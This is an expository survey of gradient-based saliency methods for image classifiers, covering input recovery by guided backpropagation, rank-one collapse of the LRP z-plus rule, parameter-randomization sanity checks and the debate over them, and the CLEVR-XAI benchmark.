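In the largest of these experiments, Nie and colleagues picked two random classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the Euclidean distance between the two classes' maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvnet, both in VGG-16 with random weights and after training. In the trained network, deconvnet's maps differed slightly more between classes than guided backpropagation's did.

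This confirms over many images what others had seen in a few examples. But a large distance between maps doesn't show that the gradient identifies the right pixels for each class. In the random VGG-16, the gradient maps also differ greatly between classes, as two maps of unrelated noise would, although the network has learned nothing about them. Class sensitivity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for explaining the choice of a class.

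In a separate check, *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) reports a similarity of 0.99 between maps for different outputs, for both guided backpropagation and RectGrad.

Kim and colleagues knew of the input-recovery result when they introduced RectGrad and argued that its layer-by-layer thresholds corrected the problem. The 0.99 figure outweighs the evidence from their attacks on the predicted class because it comes from directly comparing maps for different outputs.

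Nie and colleagues took a photograph of a panda that a trained VGG-16 classified correctly and altered it with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the network's error. The network then labelled the image "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

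This result is expected if guided backpropagation and deconvnet recover the input, because the attack hardly changed the image. The panda attack is weaker evidence that the gradient map follows the class. Gradient maps also change under small perturbations that don't change the prediction, so the change in the map when the prediction went from panda to busby could come from ReLU units switching on and off.

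To find the source of the remaining differences between maps, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the first layer up to a chosen one and left the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Loading weights beyond the first layer of the last convolutional block hardly changed the map. A network with random fully connected layers can't classify the image, but its map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's.

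They also did the reverse, loading all the trained weights except those of one layer, which stayed random. The picture was blurry when the random layer was the first convolutional layer. It was sharp but kept much of the background when the random layer was in the third block, and sharp with a clean background when it was in the fifth. So the early convolutional layers affect the map most, and the fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores, affect it least. Nie and colleagues judged these pictures by eye, but they found the same pattern in several images.

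This finding is now part of the standard description of these methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, praises deconvnet and guided backpropagation for their relatively high-resolution heatmaps but notes that they are not class discriminative.

### The negative filtering rule

In 2025, researchers grouped guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP with the z-plus rule, and deep Taylor decomposition into one family, which they called the negative filtering rule. Every rule in the family keeps positive signals or contributions and drops negative ones. The argument for input recovery can then cover the whole family without assuming Gaussian weights.

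If the weights are isotropic, meaning that a filter is equally likely to point in any direction, the average of all active filters points along the patch y, whatever the distribution of filter lengths. Reflecting an active filter w across the line through y gives a filter with the same w·y, so it is also active, and under isotropy it is equally likely to occur. The parts of the two filters perpendicular to y cancel when averaged, leaving a multiple of y.

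Two weight distributions show how much this relaxes the original assumption. Independent Gaussian weights with equal variance are isotropic. Weights on a ring, where every filter has the same length and all directions are equally likely, are also isotropic, although each filter's entries are neither Gaussian nor independent. For two-pixel patches and filters of length 1, the average is (1/π)·y/‖y‖, about 0.32·y/‖y‖.

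Weights that are independent and uniform between −1 and 1 are not isotropic, because a square extends further toward its corners than toward its sides. For the patch (2, 1), the average active filter points along (1, 0.36) instead of the patch's own direction, (1, 0.5), an error of about 7 degrees. The error is smaller for larger patches in which no single pixel dominates, because w·y is then nearly Gaussian, as a sum of many small terms. Uniform weights should therefore also give a recognisable picture.

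The 2025 account describes the backward pass through several layers as a cascade of alignments, in which the backward signal at each layer comes to resemble that layer's activations. Suppose a layer with activations a feeds a layer with activations h = ReLU(Wa), and the backward signal at h is already proportional to h. No entry of h is negative, so the backward gate blocks nothing. The signal one layer down is then proportional to

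Wᵀh = WᵀDWa

where D is the ReLU mask. If WᵀDW is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the result is proportional to a, and the alignment continues to the next layer. This is an orthogonality condition: looking only at the active units, the columns of W must be nearly perpendicular to one another and have nearly equal lengths. Wide layers with random isotropic weights satisfy it approximately if they have many more units than inputs.

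As in the one-layer proof, the active filters align any non-negative backward signal unrelated to the weights in its first step down, even if it starts out unaligned. With the true gradient, positive and negative signals cancel on average, so the backward signal doesn't become aligned.

The cascade also produces the effect that Nie and colleagues neglected in their argument for deep networks, and this effect changes what the map recovers. If the signal at the first layer's output is proportional to the activations, each filter is weighted by its response w·y. For Gaussian weights, the average of (w·y)·w over the active filters is proportional to y, without division by its norm, so bright patches remain brighter than dim ones. A deep random network with wide enough layers can therefore copy the image more faithfully than the one-layer network in the original theorem.

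RectGrad's stricter gate preserves the symmetry. For a given signal, its condition depends on a filter only through the response w·y, so it admits both a filter and its reflection or neither. But it passes only about 2% of signals at the usual setting, which leaves fewer filters to average and removes patches with weak responses altogether. The result should be a partial copy of the image that favours the strongest patterns.

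The z-plus rule reaches a similar result by another route, because activations appear directly in its formula:

Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) Rⱼ

In a wide layer with random weights, the sum that multiplies the activation aᵢ combines so many positive weights that it is roughly the same for every unit i. The relevance is then nearly proportional to the activations, regardless of which class score the backward pass starts from. If the pixel values are non-negative, the same applies at the input, so the attribution map resembles the image.

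### What remains of the image after training

Trained filters are not isotropic, and the map omits the directions they lack. For example, a layer that takes two-pixel patches might learn only the edge filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Neither filter is active on the flat patch (5, 5), so that patch adds nothing to the map. On the patch (7, 3), the first filter responds with 4, and the backward pass adds a multiple of (1, −1) to the map. This shows that the left pixel is brighter, but not that the average brightness is 5.

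In trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation maps look much like the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues compared them with the output of a simple detector that subtracts from each pixel the value of the pixel to its left. The edge detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, including those in the background, whereas guided backpropagation filtered out some of the background. It typically leaves the edges and parts of the object, drawn in fine detail.

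Nie and colleagues say that guided backpropagation and deconvnet are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This is fair for the random network but too strong for a trained one, because training affects which parts of the image appear in the maps, and the classifier uses features from the same convolutional layers. In the 2025 work, the maps are therefore interpreted as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for the inputs.

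A detail that appears in a guided backpropagation map activated a chain of units, and at each of them the filtered backward signal from the layer above was positive. The map can therefore help show which patterns the convolutional layers respond to. It doesn't establish that the detail favoured the chosen class over another, since most other classes would give nearly the same map.

A detail missing from the map is even harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier recognises boats partly from the smooth blue water around them. Smooth water contains few edges, so guided backpropagation could draw a crisp boat on an empty background, and a user might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the water. A classifier that does recognise boats by their hulls could produce an equally convincing map.

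## Maps that ignore the later layers, 2018–2021

Nie and colleagues had mixed trained and random layers in VGG-16 and judged the resulting pictures by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, turned this kind of comparison into a general test with numerical scores. In 2020, Sixt and colleagues applied the test to many more modified backward rules and found that nearly all failed. They also proved a theorem that explains why the z-plus rule fails.

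### The parameter randomization test

If a map explains what a trained network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. In cascading randomization, they replaced the weights layer by layer, from the top down, until no learned weights remained. In single-layer randomization, they replaced one layer at a time and left the others trained, which isolates the map's dependence on that layer. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one.

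In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the training labels instead of the weights, then trained a network until it got more than 95% of the random labels right. It could do this only by memorizing the images, and it did no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

The largest network in the main tests was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomized in 17 steps. The tests also covered small convolutional and fully connected networks on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. The label test used only these two small datasets.

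Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using SSIM and two other measures. The first, Spearman rank correlation, ranks the pixels in each map by score and correlates the two sets of ranks. They computed it both with and without taking absolute values of the scores, which can give opposite results. For example, the maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a rank correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without them. The second measure correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of edges in each 16×16-pixel cell.

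They also compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise to see how unrelated maps score on these measures, and every average score was within 0.002 of zero. This is a useful baseline, but two maps of the same photograph can score well above zero just because both contain the photograph's outlines.

### Results by method

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the learned weights disappeared, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation.

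With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed, but the shape of the input stayed visible, even in networks trained on random labels. To find out why, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors in place of gradients, and the images still dominated the products. With handwritten digits, the product is always zero at the black pixels, which cover most of the image, so any two maps agree there. A method can therefore use the true derivative and still produce a map that looks similar after the network has lost everything it learned.

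Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, which needs no network. Edges often coincide with the object that a classifier recognised, so a viewer who expects the map to explain the decision can easily read the edges as the reason for it.

Even the true gradient can highlight edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, and the same effect appears in a single row of pixels. Suppose each unit computes ReLU(2 · left − right) for two neighbouring pixels, and the score is the sum of all units. For the row 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, only the unit that straddles the edge is inactive, because 2·1 − 5 = −3. A pixel inside a flat stretch receives −1 from one unit and 2 from the next, for a total of 1. The last pixel before the edge receives only the −1, and the first pixel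 after it receives only the 2. The map is therefore flat except at the edge and at the two ends of the row.

A map that doesn't depend on the weights can still depend on the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that such a map could be informative, since untrained convolutional networks are useful for tasks such as removing noise from images. But the map would explain only what the architecture contributes.

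### An error in the original code

The 2018 paper understated how much guided backpropagation maps change. It reported no change at all, even with every layer random. One example uses an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. A trained network and a copy with completely random weights gave guided backpropagation maps that looked the same.

When Sixt and colleagues repeated the randomization test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they got different maps and confirmed a bug in the earlier implementation. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. According to an erratum now in the paper's code repository, guided backpropagation is invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but its map becomes distorted once the lower layers are randomized.

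The corrected result agrees with that of Nie and colleagues, who found that a random first layer blurs the picture. It also makes the X-ray comparison unreliable as evidence. The main criticism still holds, though, because randomizing the top layer alone destroys the classification without changing the map.

### Why the z-plus rule leads to a single map

The z-plus rule passes a unit's relevance to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For a whole layer, this is a matrix multiplication:

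R_lower = Z⁺ R_upper

The entry of Z⁺ in row i and column j is (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / zⱼ⁺, the share of upper unit j's relevance that goes to lower unit i. Each column therefore contains non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The backward pass through n layers multiplies the starting relevance by all of these matrices in turn:

R_input = Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ ⋯ Zₙ⁺ R_output

The matrices depend on the image and the weights but not on the class. The class affects only the starting vector.

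Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The first upper unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 30% to the second, while the second upper unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The table shows how two starting vectors change from layer to layer, one with all the relevance on the first unit and one with all of it on the second.

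| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.838 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.984 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.999 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.99999 |

The difference between the two vectors shrinks by a factor of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 in each layer. After five layers it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, and both vectors are close to (0.571, 0.429).

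Conservation alone doesn't cause this. The columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.4, 1.4) also add up to 1, as the columns of the basic LRP rule can, but with these columns the difference grows by a factor of 1.9 per layer. With two units and non-negative columns that add up to 1, the factor is at most 1 in size.

In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector c. Such a product can be written as C = cγᵀ, and for any starting vector v,

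Cv = c(γᵀv)

The term in brackets is a single number. The choice of class and the later layers' computations can change only that number, so they can only make the map brighter or dimmer or reverse its sign. Software usually scales a map before displaying it, which removes the change in brightness. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer, the z-plus map sometimes reversed its sign, so they also compared the original map with the inverted one and reported the higher of the two similarities.

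### The theorem and its conditions

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches rank one under certain conditions. The matrices must have bounded sizes and approach a limit. Neither the matrices nor their limit may have a column of zeros, and no two columns of the limit may be perpendicular.

The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Each new matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of the old ones, so every new column lies between the old ones. The widest angle therefore never grows, and under the stated conditions it shrinks to zero.

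Two non-negative columns are perpendicular only if they have no nonzero position in common. In a network, two upper units with perpendicular columns send relevance to separate sets of lower units, so their relevance never mixes and the difference between them never disappears.

Because of this condition, the collapse is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected layers, which mix all their inputs at once. A 1×1 convolution combines only the channels at one image position. The channels at each position can collapse to a fixed pattern, but the amount of relevance at each position can still vary. With 3×3 convolutions, neighbouring positions share inputs, so relevance spreads a little further in every layer. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 has a grid of only 7×7 positions. Three 3×3 convolutions are enough to spread relevance from the centre to every position, so the collapse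 there affects much of the map.

The theorem doesn't establish how fast the collapse happens, which matters because a real network has a limited number of layers. To estimate the speed, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each 3×3 convolution as 1×1. With non-negative matrices, the collapse was exponential, and after seven multiplications the columns were equal to within rounding error. The collapse was only slightly slower when half of the entries were zero.

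Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop use the z-plus rule, so the theorem covers them too. The general alpha-beta rule allows negative entries, and whether it collapses depends on how heavily it weights them. In the simulations, chains with a small negative part still collapsed.

### Patterns that point the same way

PatternNet replaces a unit's weights w with a pattern estimated from data. Sixt and colleagues rewrite the pattern as

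a = cov(h)w / (wᵀ cov(h) w)

where cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. Multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix turns it toward the direction in which the data vary most. Suppose the layer has two uncorrelated inputs with variances 9 and 1, and two units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The weights are perpendicular, but the patterns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. When every unit in a layer has nearly the same pattern, it hardly matters which unit the backward signal came from.

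VGG-16's learned patterns behave this way. Sixt and colleagues compared the two largest singular values of each pattern matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in its two directions of greatest stretch. The first was more than six times the second in almost every layer. They note that the dominance of one direction may even be desirable in PatternNet, which aims to recover the signal in the data. They have no proof for PatternAttribution, which multiplies the patterns by the weights. They base their case on measurements of a single set of pattern matrices.

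### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT propagates positive and negative contributions separately but lets them interact. At a linear layer, the positive signal passed down combines two sources:

r⁺_lower = (W⁺)ᵀ r⁺_upper + (W⁻)ᵀ r⁻_upper

W⁺ and W⁻ contain the layer's positive and negative weights, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the positive and negative signals. A mask, omitted here, keeps only the units whose activation rose relative to the reference. The second term turns a negative signal into a positive one when it passes through a negative weight. The formula for the negative signal mixes positive and negative signals in the same way. Differences between starting vectors can then remain, as they did with the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.4, 1.4).

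Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation with an ablation of DeepLIFT in which the positive signal uses only W⁺ and the negative signal only W⁻. This splits the rule into two separate chains. The positive chain is a product of non-negative matrices, and so is the negative chain once its minus signs cancel in pairs. The ablated version should therefore collapse, and in the experiments it did. This is good evidence for the explanation because the two versions differ only in the feature that matters according to the theory.

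### Measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the rules on a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. They used 200 validation images.

First they compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the rules that collapse and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. In VGG-16, the z-plus maps of one photograph of a cat and a dog were nearly identical for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel".

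The parameter randomization test separated the methods into the same two groups on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On VGG-16, maps from the collapsing rules stayed similar even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized.

To see where the class information disappears, they introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They passed two random vectors backward separately from a chosen layer, instead of starting from a class, and computed the cosine between the two resulting signals at every layer below it. If the matrices in between have collapsed, the two signals are multiples of each other. Five random vectors for each image gave 1,000 paths.

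Nearly all the methods except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99. The z-plus rule, PatternNet and the altered DeepLIFT converged fastest, while PatternAttribution converged more slowly but still exponentially. Even in the small CIFAR-10 network, the median for the z-plus rule differed from 1 by less than one part in a million. The alpha-beta rule also collapsed with its most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, the collapse was weaker on VGG-16, so the maps gained some class sensitivity, but they were noisier and lost the clean appearance that made the rule attractive.

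In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine separately at each image position. A value near 1 means that the mix of channels at that position no longer depends on the layers above, but the total relevance there may still depend on them. The class comparison is therefore more direct evidence that whole maps hardly depend on the class.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports the same failure on VGG-16 for guided backpropagation, deconvnet, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one variant of LRP. The paper treats random weights as a bug that an engineer might introduce by accident, and tests whether people would notice. Participants rejected a model with a random top layer because of its wrong labels, and rarely because of its maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounds the randomization test, and so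 dispute what it proves. Sarpong and Commey still count sanity-check failures among the common failure modes of attribution methods.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Nobody knows what the correct map would be, so when a map looks unreasonable, it is easy to blame the network. The usual image datasets also show one kind of object per picture, so users seldom have a reason to ask for the map of a second class. And some applications may not need the later layers. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, small local features can indicate the disease, and the whole brain is affected, so a map that ignores the later layers leaves out little conflicting evidence.

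Research has shown that ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape. For example, such a network classifies a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. The modified rules mostly highlight contours, so their maps may draw attention to the wrong kind of feature.

### Guided backpropagation fails differently

The rank-one theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, deconvnet or RectGrad. These methods keep the negative entries in the weight matrices, and whether the backward gate removes a signal depends on the signal itself, so no fixed matrix describes the backward pass.

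The backward gate still makes signals more alike. In a wide network with independent random weights, two unrelated backward signals have a cosine near 0. Setting their negative entries to zero raises it to 1/π, about 0.32. The next weight matrix roughly preserves the cosine, the second gate raises it to about 0.49, and the third to about 0.60. This convergence is much slower than the collapse in the table above. In guided backpropagation, the forward gate also turns the signal toward the activations, and the resulting input recovery is a stronger effect.

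These mechanisms need different remedies. Allowing negative entries in the matrices prevents rank-one collapse, but guided backpropagation's matrices already have negative entries. Guided backpropagation would have to let negative signals through by removing its backward gate, and without that gate it is the same as the gradient.

### Contrastive repairs

Several groups had noticed the weak class sensitivity of these rules before 2020 and tried to correct it. Contrastive LRP computes one z-plus map for the chosen class and another for all other classes together, then subtracts:

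map = max(0, n(R_class) − n(R_others))

The function n divides a map by the sum of its scores. In the two-unit example, the maps after five layers are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), and their difference is (0.002, −0.002). Setting the negative value to zero leaves (0.002, 0). For the opposite class, the result is (0, 0.002). After scaling, these two maps look completely different, although they come from a difference of 0.2% in the relevance.

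The repair therefore increases class sensitivity, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the collapse continues. The subtraction removes the direction that all classes share, and the map shows what is left. In a long chain, the remainder should also tend toward one direction, the one that shrinks most slowly, so many classes could end up with the same pattern or its negative. The inventors of contrastive LRP blamed the missing class information on ReLU masks and pooling switches that the rule omits. Sixt and colleagues disagree, because the matrices collapse either way.

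Contrastive Excitation Backprop, introduced alongside the z-plus version, subtracts at the top of the network instead of at the end of the backward pass. Because the z-plus rule is linear, subtracting two signals before the remaining layers gives the same result as subtracting them afterwards. Sixt and colleagues found that the contrastive method improved class sensitivity, but they warn that with additional fully connected layers below the subtraction, the maps would become insensitive to the class again.

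*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes maps for all classes and compares them to remove less relevant pixels. For a photograph of a bird, the ordinary LRP map still showed the bird after several blocks of VGG-16 were randomized, whereas the modified LRP map lost much of its structure. The same change made gradient times input pass a test it had failed. Its map for a network trained on random labels no longer showed the shape of a handwritten 3. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the relevant ones.

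### Composite LRP

Composite LRP applies the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The basic rule preserves negative relevance, so the class information reaches the last convolutional layer intact.

On VGG-16, this partly works. Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the later layers changes composite LRP maps, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or darker. The fine structure inside each region stays the same. The three fully connected layers can determine how much relevance each coarse region gets, but the alpha-beta rule then fills in the details the same way for every class. Guided Grad-CAM has the same limitation.

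ResNet-50 gains much less. It averages each feature map over the whole image just before its single fully connected layer. In the backward pass, this average gives every position of the last convolutional layer the same gradient vector, so the layers above provide no information about where the evidence for a class lies. The alpha-beta rule then applies on the 7×7 grid, where relevance spreads quickly, and the maps collapse again. A setting that looks adequate on VGG-16 can therefore fail on a different architecture.

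### Learning to invert the network

In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) replace the hand-written rule with one fitted to data. They look for a source signal in the input that preserves as much as possible of the information shared by the input and the output. Computing this information directly is impractical, so they minimise a reconstruction error instead. Starting from the output, the method learns to reconstruct each layer's activations from the signal already reconstructed for the layer above.

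For a fully connected layer, this is linear regression. If X contains the layer's activations over many examples and S the reconstructed signals above them, both with their means subtracted, the backward matrix is

B = XSᵀ(SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here λ is a small constant that prevents overfitting. To explain a particular image, the method also applies the forward gate, which adapts the general reconstruction to that image.

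PatternNet also fits a regression, but for each unit separately, while the joint regression uses the inverse matrix to correct for the overlap between units. In the earlier example with variances 9 and 1, PatternNet's patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.98. If S contains the two units' actual outputs and λ is zero, the joint regression gives the columns (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which are perpendicular and exactly undo the layer. This removes the specific cause of PatternNet's collapse. In a deep network, S is a reconstruction that has lost information, so the correction will be less complete.

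Deng and colleagues report that, on two datasets, their maps were very sensitive to the class and located the object well. Their method also produced readable maps for networks without convolutions, while the other backward rules they tried did not. This matters because small convolution filters can produce a clear picture even in a random network.

A backward rule fitted to data, including PatternNet's, can also highlight features that the network doesn't use, because regression finds whatever varies together with the output. Suppose a classifier recognises boats only by their hulls, but most of the boats in the data are on water. The units that respond to water will usually be active when the boat logit is high, so a reconstruction from that logit can include the water even if those units don't affect the logit.

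## The dispute over the tests, 2020–2026

Defenders of the modified rules answered that the randomization test was faulty. Their best evidence comes from occlusion, a test that covers the regions a map scores highest and measures how far the network's output falls. Occlusion ranks the methods in nearly the reverse order of the randomization test.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues compared the two tests on ResNet-50 and two other ImageNet networks, with 1000 images. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 image regions with the highest average score in each map, one after another, with the same regions of a blurred copy, which removes texture but keeps the colours. On this test, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. On the randomization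 test, guided backpropagation did worse than all three.

The disagreement is surprising because both tests apply a gradual disturbance, occlusion to the image and randomization to the network. Binder and colleagues give two reasons to blame the randomization test.

### Noise counts as a pass

Grainy maps score well in the randomization test because unrelated noise is enough to give a low SSIM. Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation and the mean squared difference between maps have the same weakness.

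The last measure makes the problem easy to see. If both maps are scaled so that their average squared score is 1, then

mean squared difference = 2 − 2 · (cosine similarity)

Unrelated maps with scores centred on zero differ by about 2. In the experiments, the differences for the gradient and integrated gradients were close to 2. Their maps may have followed the change in the weights, or they may only be mostly noise. The difference could be close to 2 in either case, so passing the test doesn't prove that a method is faithful.

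Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, mention a remedy by Hedström and colleagues that uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. For example, if two maps share a pattern and each adds unrelated noise with the same variance as the pattern, their correlation is only 0.5. If each map is an average over 50 samples with independent noise, the correlation rises to 0.98.

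The noise problem explains only why the gradient scores so well. To explain why guided backpropagation scores so badly, its defenders also need a separate reason why a good map should stay similar when the later layers are randomized.

### What should survive randomization

Binder and colleagues offer three such reasons. For the first, they write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ contains the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g contains the layers that the test randomizes. If a pixel doesn't affect φ's output, it doesn't affect the network's output either, whatever g computes. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.

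They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to layer 12 and randomizing the rest five times. The LRP maps still highlighted a face and hat, the outline of a fish, and a golf ball and flagstick, while a lake's surface and the grass still scored low. Uniform surfaces already had low scores in a map of the activations at layer 12.

This argument is sound for pixels that the lower layers ignore. It does not apply to how a map should divide its scores among the remaining pixels, and the randomized layers ought to affect that division.

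The second reason applies to networks with shortcut connections. If the shortcut around a layer contributes 8 to a logit and the layer itself contributes 2, randomizing the layer might change the 2 to −1. The logit drops from 10 to 7, but it still comes mostly from the shortcut. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution near the top of ResNet-34 and found that the 1000 logits before and after were clearly correlated. The LRP map barely changed. When they split the map in two, the part from the shortcut stayed practically the same, while the weaker part from the random layer changed a lot.

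In this case the map should stay similar, because the network's behaviour did. But guided backpropagation is also insensitive to the later layers of VGG-16, which has no shortcut connections.

The third reason covers any ReLU network. Randomizing the upper layers leaves the activations below them as they were, and large activations will probably still contribute most to whatever comes next. To make this precise, Binder and colleagues take a set of large activations and a set of small ones, where every large activation is at least K times every small one. Both sets feed a unit with random Gaussian weights. If the large set's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small set's total exceeds it is at most

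1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_small / n_large))

where n_small and n_large are the numbers of activations in the two sets. With sets of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. With a hundred small activations for every large one, it rises to 25%. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them to be low.

The theorem concerns a single unit. To get from large contributions to high scores in a map, they also need the map to give more relevance to inputs that contribute more. They prove this for gradient times input, Shapley values (which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs) and the alpha-beta rule. The theorem offers little support for guided backpropagation, the method most in need of defense, because guided backpropagation lacks this property. For example, if two inputs have activations 10 and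 1 and weights 0.5 and 2, they contribute 5 and 2 to the unit, but guided backpropagation passes back signals in the ratio 0.5 to 2.

The objection by Binder and colleagues also doesn't account for signs. Under random weights, a strongly active region is as likely to count against a class as for it. A signed map should often show this as a change of sign in individual regions, while a z-plus map can only change sign everywhere at once. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their objection applies most strongly to tests that use absolute scores.

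They accept that changing the weights should change the map, and they would keep randomization as a yes-or-no test of whether it does, but they object to using the similarity score to rank methods that pass. They also suggest leaving out pixels the network doesn't respond to and the part of the map that comes through shortcuts, though both corrections would make the test harder to apply to every architecture.

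None of this explains why Sixt and colleagues found nearly identical maps for two classes in the same trained network. Large activations can explain why the maps highlight some of the same regions, but two logits with different values and weights should still produce visible differences.

### Whether the task caused the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps for trained and random networks to the data. In a standard image of a handwritten digit, everything except the digit is blank. A random network may respond to the digit for that reason alone, while a trained network should respond to it because the digit determines the label. Similar maps are then correct for both networks, so their similarity is not evidence for or against the method.

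They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the test uses. To separate the influence of the network from that of the task, they compare trained and random networks over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x)

Here S is the map of image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. The original test is the special case that includes only natural tasks.

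They then built tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one:

- In the first, they deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit picture. One network had to name the addition and another the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy.
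- In the third, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only objects from one group of five classes determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%.

In all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained network differed visibly from those of the random network. In the second task, the maps highlighted the added shape or the digit, whichever the network had to name. In the third, the random network and the network without fine-tuning highlighted both photographs, while the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso. Plain gradient maps showed the same pattern, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in this test to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

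This is a good answer to the comparison with an edge detector, which would mark the espresso and the baboon alike. But the evidence is example maps without similarity scores, and the networks being compared differ in their lower layers too. A network that never needs to recognise baboons can suppress them in its convolutional layers, and its guided backpropagation map will then leave them out even if the map does not depend on any later layer. Nie and colleagues had already found that trained convolutional layers remove background from these maps.

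Yona and Greenfeld themselves suggest that the corrected test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. It checks only whether the map depends on the network at all, and most users want to know much more than that.

### A benchmark with known answers

Both tests described so far lack a correct map to compare with. Arras and colleagues tried to supply one with CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes that each contain 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the map should highlight the sphere. The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about one object, and 100,000 complex questions that may involve comparing objects.

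The network processes the picture with four convolutional layers and the question with a separate part. Fully connected layers then combine the question with pairs of positions in the picture. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Arras and colleagues scored each map in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the N highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where N is the number of pixels in the object. An average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a uniform map would get about 0.03 on both. The table gives the average results for simple questions that the network answered correctly. Large targets have more than 1000 pixels.

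| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus with a separate pixel rule | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
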